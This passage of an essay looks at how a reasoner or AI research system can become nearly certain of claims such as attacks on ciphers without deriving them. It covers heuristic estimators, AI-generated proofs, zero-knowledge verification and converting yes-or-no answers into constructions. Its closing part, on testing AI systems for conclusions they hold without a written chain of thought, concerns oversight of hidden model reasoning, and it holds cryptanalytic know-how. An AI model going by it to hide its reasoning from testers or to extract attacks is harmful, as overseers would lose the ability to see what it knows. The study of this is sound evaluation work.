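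The default rule is the presumption of independence, which Terence Tao had already described in much the same words. Unless some argument shows that two quantities are related, the estimator treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this from running experiments or random simulations, since an estimator would analyze the structure of a problem without sampling any cases.

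"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" presents as its main open problem whether any estimator can accept intuitively valid heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones. The problem is serious because a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, can be overturned by a later argument. Someone who mentioned only the correlations that raised an estimate might raise it a lot without saying anything false. A research system that has read the literature on a cipher faces a similar problem, because people publish weaknesses far more often than searches that found none.

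*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it puts the number of splits of 10,000 at 59, but the arguments it already has imply that 59 is too low, its estimate should have been higher. The paper also explored a stricter idea, that the estimates should be right on average over a whole family of problems, but found obstacles in two test cases.

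It also states a no-coincidence principle, which holds that for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument can adequately explain it to the estimator. In 2025 Neyman posed a precise version for reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another such string without losing information. In a random circuit, about 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros, so a circuit with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence. Neyman conjectures that there is a fast checker that would accept a short explanation for each of these circuits but would accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

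In 2025 the centre also took up the narrower aim of estimating a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its programme has so far produced conditions, partial results and conjectures, but no method that an assessor could use to calculate a probability for a given cipher.

### Conjectures that held for a very long time

Many people believe a conjecture because it has held in every case checked so far. The history of number theory gives some idea of how strong that evidence is.

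| Claim | Holds at least up to | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya (1919): among the numbers up to x, at least half have an odd number of prime factors | x = 906,150,256 | Haselgrove, 1958; Tanaka found the smallest exception, 906,150,257, in 1980 |
| Mertens (1897): the running total M(x) stays between −√x and √x | x = 10^16 | Odlyzko and te Riele, 1985, without finding a particular x |
| The estimate li(x) always exceeds π(x), the number of primes up to x | x = 10^19 | Littlewood, 1914; the first known crossing lies near 1.4 × 10^316 |

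Pólya's conjecture shows that a long run of successes can end. After N successes in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning from repeated trials, assigns a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) to one more success, which is almost 1 when N is 900 million. But it assigns only (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about one half, to the claim that the next N cases will all succeed, and zero to the claim that every later case will. By this rule, the enormous computation supporting Goldbach's conjecture would justify only about a one-half probability that the conjecture holds for as many cases again.

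The checked cases supported the Mertens conjecture, but a heuristic argument counted against it. To compute M(x), we go through the whole numbers up to x, skipping any divisible by a square above 1, and add 1 for each with an even number of prime factors and subtract 1 for each with an odd number. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the total is a random walk, and a random walk passes √x infinitely often. It does so very slowly, though, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of x, which is only about 3.6 at x = 10^16. Greg Hurst's computation up to that point found no value of M(x) beyond 0.58 times √x once x was above 200, but it covered little of the relevant scale.

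Exceptions can also stay rare however large the numbers get. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak assumed the Riemann hypothesis and a second unproved claim, and estimated that π(x) exceeds li(x) for a proportion of about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even someone who could sample numbers of any size would almost always find li(x) larger.

In *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), the philosopher Alan Baker argued that the cases anyone checks are a biased sample, because they are all small and size often matters in arithmetic. He concluded that checking more instances should not by itself raise our confidence in a claim about all numbers. I think this goes a little too far for Goldbach's conjecture, where the heuristic argument indicates the direction of the bias. Small even numbers have the fewest splits into two primes and are the most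 likely to fail, so the checks covered the riskiest cases. For the Mertens conjecture, the riskiest cases were numbers too large to check.

Claims about graphs and algorithms can also fail because of a peculiar counterexample, which evidence about typical cases does little to rule out. Hadwiger's conjecture states that if a network needs t colours to give neighbouring points different colours, it can be shrunk to t points that are all joined to each other. Bollobás, Catlin and Erdős proved in 1980 that this holds for almost every graph. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists a claimed counterexample among the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and one summary in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) ranks it among the most shocking results of the set.

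On 26 October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI released the model's output for experts to examine. Of these examples, this one is most like the belief that a cipher is safe, because in both cases the main evidence is that capable people looked for a fast procedure and didn't find one. They tried the procedures they could think of, which are a biased sample in Baker's sense.

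Some unproved claims that mathematicians confidently believed have also turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and it implies strong limits on how unevenly the primes can be distributed. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026). Mathematicians had other grounds for believing it, and they did not wait for a proof before building on it. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* notes how many other results rest on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Miller's original primality test of 1976 depended on a generalised form of it. Under that assumption, trying about a million fixed bases determines whether a 1,024-bit number is prime, with no random choices. When a machine-checked proof of the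 hypothesis appeared on 20 November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* observed that the conclusion surprised no mathematician.

### Hearing the result from someone else

A reasoner that declines to prove a claim may still read that someone else has proved it. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned of possible flaws in results lacking a formal proof.

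Some manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results had such a proof. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the written argument, on OpenAI's word, or on whatever checks specialists have had time to make. A company representative said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

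Corrections began within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. According to thezvi, none of the three had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements and citations.

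Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, or 0.4 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how many are wrong because few people have read most of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to turn out to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. According to Infobae, he worries about the manuscripts that Lean has not checked, which make up more than half of the total.

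*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision in all eleven. This is some evidence that such conclusions are more reliable than the written proofs. The sample is small, though. If only 76 per cent of such conclusions were sound, a run of eleven would still occur about one time in twenty.

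The same paper shows why repeated reviews don't work like rounds of Miller–Rabin. Twelve rounds of checks with leading AI models found no error in a draft proof of another old problem, the Manin constant conjecture. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 75% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 17 million times. It is more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot, so twelve favourable reviews from similar models may be little more evidence than one.

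A machine-checked proof removes most of this difficulty, because Lean's acceptance doesn't depend on anybody's judgement of the argument. Outsiders can also repeat the check. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library against a common version of Lean's main library to measure the proofs. But Xie compiled no projects for a survey of 38 prominent families, and relied on labels and partial inspection to record a formal proof of the headline result for 19 of them.

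Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers take it to mean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that its compilers translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, or 22 per cent. In another collection of 3,604 statements, contributors had made 511 such corrections by October 2026.

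OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, from September, is an important example of this problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the result's Lean code with the written paper and found that they differ, often because the code puts stronger conditions on certain functions. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. The theorem may still be true, and Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times.

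An announcement can also overstate what the proof establishes. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof yields a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. A reasoner that updated on the press release could be nearly certain of a statement that nobody has proved, even if the code contained no mistake.

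The Riemann proof had better support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with the company's model Claude. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford gave the proof a 98 to 99 per cent chance of being correct before the checks were finished, with the caution that the checkers still had to make sure it proved the intended hypothesis. A day after the release, the Lean community confirmed that the statement matched the hypothesis, that all 175,187 files compiled, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independently written checking programs agreed, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

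People act on such reports before anyone has finished checking them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him a number of technical complications in his own work, but that he did not know whether anybody understood the proof (relayed by 72news.ru, *FT*, 2026). The proof had not yet passed review.

A reasoner's first impression can be a bad guide to such news. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when one mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the manuscripts, the model dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. But specialists who examined the most famous result, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, generally agreed that it was correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann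 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which was published on 19 October and summarised by Infobae.

### Whether this counts as knowledge

In *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof*, A. C. Paseau (2015) argues that evidence short of proof can amount to knowledge, although mathematicians commonly say that nobody knows an unproved claim, however strong the evidence. He also argues that some of what mathematicians regard as deductive knowledge isn't deductive. A number theorist who cites a theorem from another field, for instance, has often read only its statement and relies on the referees and the theorem's reputation.

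Randomised tests sharpen the dispute because their error rates can be so low. *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (Fallis 1997) finds no good epistemic reason for mathematicians to accept ordinary proofs and reject probabilistic ones. Ordinary proofs also go wrong, much more often than once in 1.6 billion. The audit of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most demanding journals in the field, found that seven of 50 papers printed a false theorem because they left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

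In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert can become convinced just by working through it, without trusting its author. A record of 20 successful rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test isn't transferable, because its author might have tried thousands of bases and printed only the 20 that a composite number happened to pass. A sceptical reader can rerun the test with new bases, but would then be convinced by the new test rather than the published record.

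I find Easwaran's account of mathematical practice persuasive, although machine-checked proofs fit it less well, because no expert can work through 17 million lines. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checkers, so readers do not have to trust Alpöge, but they still have to trust several programs. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. One can accept that criticism and still have a credence of 0.99 or more that the theorem is true.

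In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) explains this confidence by arguing that striking coincidences in mathematics tend to have reasons. If Goldbach's conjecture first failed at some 30-digit number, after the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes had grown steadily up to that point, something would have to account for the failure, and nobody can imagine what. This explains the confidence well, but it also shows a weakness, since a clever counterexample could reveal a reason that nobody had imagined.

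Fallis and Easwaran agree that a number that has passed enough rounds of a probabilistic primality test is almost certainly prime. They disagree about what a mathematical community should publish and build on, but this makes little difference to laboratories or banks.

### From primes to ciphers

One can be nearly certain of a claim without proving it if its falsehood would probably have been caught. Each round of the Miller–Rabin primality test catches a composite number with probability at least three-quarters. Goldbach's conjecture was most likely to fail among small numbers, and people have checked those. One can be just as confident in a theorem that somebody else has proved in Lean if outsiders have rerun the check and compared the formal statement with the intended one.

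The claim that a cipher has no attack does not meet this condition. Years of failed attempts to find one are some evidence for the claim, but the searchers share their training and methods, and an attack may be as unusual as a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture. A credence of 0.95 that the cipher is safe might be reasonable, but 0.999999 would need an argument that nobody has for the ciphers in common use.

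It is much easier to become nearly certain of the opposite claim, that an attack exists, because a single reliable report is enough. Suppose the research system starts with a credence of 0.05 in an attack. A rumour that is three times as likely to circulate if an attack exists as if none does raises this to about 0.14, already above the 0.1 at which the bank in the earlier example should replace the cipher. Reaching the 0.99 needed for a public announcement takes evidence that is about 1,900 times as likely if an attack exists. No rumour is nearly that strong, but a proof that an attack exists quite possibly is, if several programs have checked it and cryptographers have compared its statement with the real cipher.

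In early December 2026, the *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI listed a Washington Post report that technology firms were speeding up their encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. The aggregator marked the item as a rumour. If the report is accurate, those firms changed their plans because of a result whose derivation they had never seen.

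## Being sure that a design exists without having the design

A firm can replace its encryption because it has heard of an attack, but someone who wants to read the firm's messages needs the attack itself. Similarly, being certain that a decryption key exists doesn't help anyone find it. Anyone who intercepts a message encrypted with a 128-bit key knows for certain that some key decrypts it. But if the cipher is sound, they should consider each bit of the key equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a guess at the whole key has one chance in 2^128 of being right.

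The gap between being sure that something exists and having it is narrower for other constructions, such as a factor of a number, a winning move or a written-out attack. In some cases, a modest number of further beliefs closes the gap.

### Proofs that identify nothing

In 1999 Richard Crandall, Ernst Mayer and Jason Papadopoulos showed that 2^(2^24) + 1, a number with more than five million digits, is composite. They used a relative of the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is not prime without producing a factor. Their result made it certain that the number has factors, but they did not find any.

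The game of Chomp has a similar gap. Two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom left-hand square is poisoned. A player chooses a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The first player can always force a win on any bar with more than one square, by an argument known as strategy stealing:

1. The game always ends and never in a draw, so one of the two players can force a win.
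2. Suppose the second player can. Then that player has a winning reply even when the first player opens by eating only the top right-hand square.
3. Whatever that reply is, it would have removed the top right-hand square anyway. The first player could have opened with it and left exactly the same position, so the first player can force a win after all, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument doesn't show which opening move wins. On a bar with two rows, eating only the top right-hand square wins, and on a square bar, eating everything except the left column and the bottom row wins. But on a 6-by-10 bar, someone who knows only the general argument is certain that at least one of 59 opening moves wins, and may have a credence of only a few per cent that any particular one does.

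Paul Erdős's probabilistic method, which he introduced in 1947, proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has some chance of producing it. Suppose we draw 1,024 points, join every pair with a red or a blue line, and want no group of 20 points to have all its lines in one colour. We choose each line's colour by tossing a coin. A group of 20 points has 190 lines, which all match with probability 2 × 2^(−190). There are about 5.5 × 10^41 such groups, so the expected number with matching lines is about 7 × 10^(−16). Since this is less than 1, at least one colouring has no group of 20 points whose lines all match.

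The proof exhibits no colouring, but anyone who tosses a coin 523,776 times will almost certainly produce one that works. Confirming that it works is much harder, because checking every group at a billion a second would take more than 10^25 years. When suitable objects are common, an existence proof of this type comes close to providing one. But the same method can also prove that an object exists when a random choice would succeed once in 10^100 attempts, and tossing a coin is then useless for finding it. So it matters whether a reasoner believes that some design of a certain type works or that most of them do.

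### Convincing someone without showing them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston observe in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the natural way to prove a number is composite is to write down its factors, which reveals them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s. Such proofs rely on chance and on an exchange between the two parties.

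Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a game that shows how this works. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, N, without revealing N. She brings two buckets and says that each already contains 100 − N marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both buckets.

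Suppose instead that the cups contain 30 and 40 marbles. To pass, Alice needs 70 marbles in the bucket that receives the first cup and 60 in the other. But Bob chooses the pairing after she has filled the buckets, and if he chooses the other one, he counts 90 and 110. She therefore gets away with it half the time. If they repeat the game with fresh buckets and Bob chooses at random each time, she survives k rounds with probability

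(1/2)^k,

which is about 3 per cent after five rounds and 0.1 per cent after ten.

Bob's confidence also depends on how much he trusted Alice at the start. Glaser (2015) gives 50 per cent confidence after one round and 95 per cent after five, which is close to 1 − (1/2)^k after k rounds. If Bob at first gave Alice only a 10 per cent chance of being honest, five successful rounds would raise that to 78 per cent and ten would raise it to 99 per cent.

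Bob learns nothing about N because he knew before the game that an honest Alice would produce two totals of 100. He could have written the whole record of the game himself. In Glaser and colleagues' terms, his beliefs about the number of marbles are the same before and after the game. His credence that the cups match can therefore approach 1 while his credence in each possible value of N stays the same.

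### An inspector who must not see the warhead

Future arms-control treaties may cover nuclear warheads in storage, and inspectors would then have to tell genuine warheads from dummies. They could pass neutrons through each object and record how many get through, but this would also produce a picture of a secret design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a physical version of the marble game to avoid producing that picture.

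Its buckets are detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. The host country and the inspector agree in advance on a total, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would register with no object in front of it. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add at each position and secretly preloads the difference. If the warhead would add 300, the host preloads 700. The inspector then chooses which of two preloaded sets of detectors goes behind the inspected object and which goes behind a reference warhead she trusts. A genuine object brings every detector to about 1,000. If an altered object lets through enough neutrons to add 400 bubbles, its detector shows 1,100. Chance alone moves the count by only about 32, so the discrepancy is clear. The preloads must vary randomly in the same way as real counts, so that the inspector can't learn anything from the noise either.

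Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes a 2013 simulation in which lead replaced the tungsten rings of a test object. With 60 to 65 detectors, the most effective statistical test missed the change less than 1 per cent of the time. It also flagged 5 per cent of genuine objects, which the inspector would have to test again.

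Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. An arrangement identical to the reference gave counts scattered around the agreed total, as expected. Of four altered arrangements, three stood out clearly, but the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that would occur by chance 1.3 per cent of the time. They recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They also calculated that a host who presents nine fakes and one genuine reference could escape detection with probability 0.19 if each mismatched test misses a fake one time in ten. Two independent inspections would reduce this to about 0.04.

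The experiment supports the principle, but it did not involve a warhead. The method also shows only that two objects match, so a fake reference would let matching fakes through. Its secrecy depends on the host's honesty, because a host who cheats produces counts that reveal something about the objects. Other instruments may reveal a little information even when everyone is honest. With the method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors can infer upper limits on an object's contents, though a thick enough filter makes those limits uninformative. The 2023 paper *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still describes the best protocol as not fully worked out.

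In all these schemes, someone already has the construction. Alice knows N, and the host can preload the detectors only because it knows the warhead's design. A zero-knowledge proof passes confidence from a party that has the design to one that doesn't.

The research system in our example could be in the inspector's position. If cryptographers gave it a zero-knowledge proof that they had an attack, the system could become nearly certain that the attack exists without getting any closer to writing it. But most evidence isn't designed to hide how an attack works. A system that becomes confident by reading about partial results and failed defences also learns where an attacker should look.

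### Reading a solution off yes-or-no answers

Beliefs about existence can add up to a construction if they are specific enough. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of making a set of conditions true by choosing whether each of several variables is true or false. Take three variables, A, B and C, and three conditions:

- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

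Suppose a predictor will say only whether a solution of a given description exists, and is always right. It has already said that these conditions have a solution. Three more questions are enough to find one:

1. Is there a solution in which A is true? The answer is yes, so we make A true.
2. Is there a solution in which A is true and B is true? The answer is no, so we make B false.
3. Is there a solution in which A is true, B is false and C is true? The answer is yes, so we make C true.

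Setting A true, B false and C true satisfies all three conditions. With n variables, the procedure takes n questions, or n + 1 if we first have to ask whether any solution exists. For 100 variables, that is about 100 questions instead of a search through 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations.

An attack on a cipher can be written as a computer file, which is a string of zeros and ones. In principle, someone could ask a predictor whether a working attack of a certain length begins with a 1, then whether one begins with 11 (or with 01, if the answer was no), and so on. About 10,000 correct answers would spell out a 10,000-bit attack, even though each answer expresses only a belief about whether an attack exists in an ever narrower class. This would work without the predictor writing a derivation or the person following one, provided that the predictor could answer correctly some other way.

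### When the answers are only probable

No real predictor is always right, so suppose it has credences instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a problem has exactly one solution, that the solution consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and that the predictor gets each choice right with an independent probability of 0.99. The chance that it gets all of them right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

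If a solution consists of 100 independent choices, each with a 0.999 chance of being right, the chance that the whole solution is right is 0.90. A credence of 0.99 would be near-certainty for most decisions that depend on a single choice, but a solution built from 100 such choices is more likely to be wrong than right. With 10,000 choices, an accuracy of 0.999 per choice gives a fully correct solution about once in 22,000 attempts, and a 0.90 chance requires an accuracy of 0.99999.

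These figures assume that nobody can check whether the finished solution works, but in a satisfiability problem anyone can, by going through the conditions one by one. If the 100 choices fail, the searcher can try reversing each choice on its own, which gives 100 variants, and then each pair of choices, which gives 4,950 more. This finds the solution if the predictor made at most two mistakes, so about 5,000 quick checks raise the chance of success from 0.37 to 0.92. Checking every set of three reversals takes another 161,700 checks and raises it to 0.98. If the predictor reports its credences honestly, the searcher can speed this up by first reversing the choices about which the predictor was least sure.

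A tester can easily check an attack on a cipher by encrypting something with a known key and seeing whether the attack recovers the key. A proposed medicine is much harder to check because each candidate may need a clinical trial, so a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about each of 100 features would be far less useful for medicines than for attacks on ciphers.

Repeating each question can improve the individual answers if the predictor's mistakes are independent. If it is right nine times in ten, the majority of nine such answers is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But a predictor that has learned a false pattern will make the same mistake every time. Suppose it is always right about 99 of the 100 choices and always wrong about the other. Asking each question 1,000 times still gives a wrong solution, but reversing the choices one at a time and checking each result corrects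 it within 100 attempts.

Checking can also become impractical when errors share a cause, as with the reviewers who all overlooked the same error in a proof. If a single false assumption makes the predictor wrong about 30 of the 100 choices, there are about 3 × 10^25 sets of 30 to try. If the errors were independent, a predictor with an accuracy of 0.99 would almost never make that many.

### Where the conversion fails

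The procedure needs answers about partial solutions, and some predictors can't supply them. In the satisfiability example, fixing A leaves a smaller satisfiability problem, so a predictor for the original problem can also answer the next question. Bellare and Goldwasser (1991), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, note that this works for all the problems known as NP-complete, which are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly. They also show that it doesn't work for every problem with quickly checkable solutions. Under an assumption that they regard as natural but that nobody had proved, they construct a problem for which no efficient procedure can find solutions by asking only whether solutions exist. (The assumption is that, for computations allowed to take doubly exponential time, finding solutions is sometimes harder than checking them.)

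Their result protects less than it appears to. It applies only when the searcher is restricted to questions of the original form, but as Pitassi (1995) points out, one can always reduce a search problem to some related yes-or-no problem. Computers can quickly determine whether a number is composite, and widely used cryptography has long relied on the fact that this doesn't yield the factors. But suppose a predictor could also determine whether a number has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than some limit. For 91, the answer is no for a limit of 6 and yes for a limit of 7, so 7 is a factor. A composite number of 1,024 bits has such a factor no greater than 2^512, so halving the range with each question would find one in about 512 questions. Whether yes-or-no answers can be converted into a solution therefore depends on which questions the predictor can and will answer.

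When there are several solutions, the questions have to be asked in sequence, with each one taking account of the earlier choices. In the three-variable example, if we ask separately whether A, B and C can each be true in some solution, the answer is yes each time, because A true, B false, C true is one solution and A false, B true, C false is another. But making all three variables true breaks the last condition. Richard Karp, Eli Upfal and Avi Wigderson studied whether this step-by-step process can be carried out in parallel in *Are search and decision problems computationally equivalent*, and found the answer much less clear than for ordinary computation.

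Reading the questions also takes time, since each of the n questions must describe a problem with up to n variables. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar give reasons to doubt that any method can bring the total number of steps for satisfiability down to nearly the length of the original problem. The extra reading slows the conversion but doesn't prevent it.

The most important limit for the research system is that its reasons for believing an attack exists may not be evidence about the attack's details. If it has a credence of 0.97 because most similar ciphers have failed, it may still have no better than even odds on any detail of how this one fails. The intercepted key is the extreme case, since the key certainly exists but the odds on every digit are even. If the system instead has a credence of 0.99 in each successive detail, it is close to having the attack, even if no one has asked it to write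 the attack out. An assessor who measures only the system's credence that an attack exists can't tell these two cases apart.

### Whether it helps to know that something can be done

Merely believing that a design exists can lead to finding one, because the belief can persuade people to look. Suppose a month of searching costs one unit, a design is worth 100, and each month has a 2 per cent chance of finding a design if there is one. If someone has a credence of 0.3 that a design exists, the expected value of a month's search is 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.6, less than its cost, so they never start. A report that removes all doubt raises the expected value to 2. Searching is then worthwhile every month until it succeeds, which takes 50 months on average.

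In this example the report doesn't speed up the search, but a hint about which of five equally promising approaches works would. Concentrating on that approach would raise the monthly chance of success to 10 per cent and cut the average search to ten months. The effect of announcing that something is possible is therefore easy to confuse with the effect of the clues that come with the announcement.

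The reaction of German nuclear scientists to the bombing of Hiroshima is a possible historical example. Britain held ten of them, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house, from July to December 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations (Europhysics News, 2007). When they heard the news on 6 August, they at first took it for a bluff to make Japan surrender, but the official announcement convinced them, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Eight days after the first news, Heisenberg gave the lecture discussed in GSI's *Heisenberg's lecture of August 14, 1945 at Farm Hall*.

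Gottstein writes that by 1941 Heisenberg already considered a bomb feasible in principle, though beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means too. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a talk from February 1942 in which he showed that he understood the basics of how to obtain the material. The record therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the news of Hiroshima enabled him to work out in a week what he had missed in years. He learned from it mainly that a bomb was practicable, since he already thought one was possible. The internees' accounts are poor evidence of what they had known. *Bomb Apologetics* describes how they had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies, and then came up with a self-serving story to explain their failures.

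A more recent case is closer to the cipher. In March 2026, researchers at Google announced that future quantum computers could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things, with fewer resources than previously thought. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that the group wanted to let others verify the claim without giving them "a roadmap for bad actors". The group therefore withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run, and published a zero-knowledge proof. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the proof establishes that the group has a circuit of a stated size that performs one key step correctly on most inputs.

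The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a design with similar resource requirements. Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, says that Schrottenloher combined ideas from the group's earlier papers. One of those papers had described a key technique for a different purpose. The published literature contained most of what a searcher needed, even if the zero-knowledge proof leaked nothing.

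*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that went further, in which more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the resources needed for the same step. By 26 July their best circuit scored more than 50 per cent below Google's reported figure on a measure that combines a circuit's size with its number of resource-intensive operations, although the comparison is inexact because the circuits had to meet different requirements. The participants started from published designs and had a program that automatically checked every submission, which made it possible to turn uncertain guesses into a working circuit.

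Gidney believes that this type of announcement fails to protect a secret partly because it attracts attention, and partly because knowing that a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The anecdote shows that confidence can help, but people rarely tell stories about students who made the same mistake and failed. The quantum circuits don't isolate the effect of knowing that a solution exists either, since the searchers also had a numerical target, relevant papers and a lot of publicity.

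Keegan Ryan later found bugs in Google's published proof code that let the checker accept invalid circuits, and Google fixed them. An announcement can attract searchers even if the proof behind it is faulty, because their belief that the design exists prompts them to look for it.

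## Testing AI systems for conclusions they have not worked out

A laboratory has to question its research system and compare the answers with the truth to find out whether the system believes an attack on the cipher exists. Searching the system's records for a derivation can't settle this, because the system may have formed the belief without one. Since nobody knows the truth about the cipher, the test has to use other claims, whose answers the tester knows and the system has never seen.

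### What a sound test needs

Suppose the tester collects 100 ciphers similar to the one in question. Cryptographers settled whether each has an attack only after the system's training data ended, so that data can't include the results. The tester asks the system to state immediately, without working anything out, its credence that each cipher has an attack.

The share of right answers means little unless it is compared with what guessing would achieve. If 70 of the 100 ciphers have an attack, a system can score 70 per cent by always answering yes, without knowing anything about any particular cipher. A score of 72 per cent would then be almost no evidence of knowledge. If only 50 of the ciphers had an attack, a system that tossed a coin for each answer would score at least 72 per cent less than once in 100,000 tests.

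The tester also needs the credences themselves, because a system can be right often and still be far too sure. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average over all the claims of

(c − o)²,

where c is the stated credence and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.95 to each of 100 claims. If 95 of them are true, it scores about 0.05. If only 70 are true, it scores 0.27, so it would have done better to admit complete ignorance. A system is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the claims to which it gives 0.95 are true, about 60 per cent of those to which it gives 0.6, and so on.

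A tester needs about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the probability that it answers 300 independent questions correctly is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Questions about ciphers of the same design may not be independent, so 300 of them might provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

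Even a perfect score does not show whether the system recognised a pattern or carried out the whole derivation without writing any of it down.

### Derivations that leave no trace

Language models normally write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester can prevent this by requiring an immediate answer and checking that the provider reports no hidden reasoning. The model then has to reach the answer inside the network, during the calculation that produces its next word.

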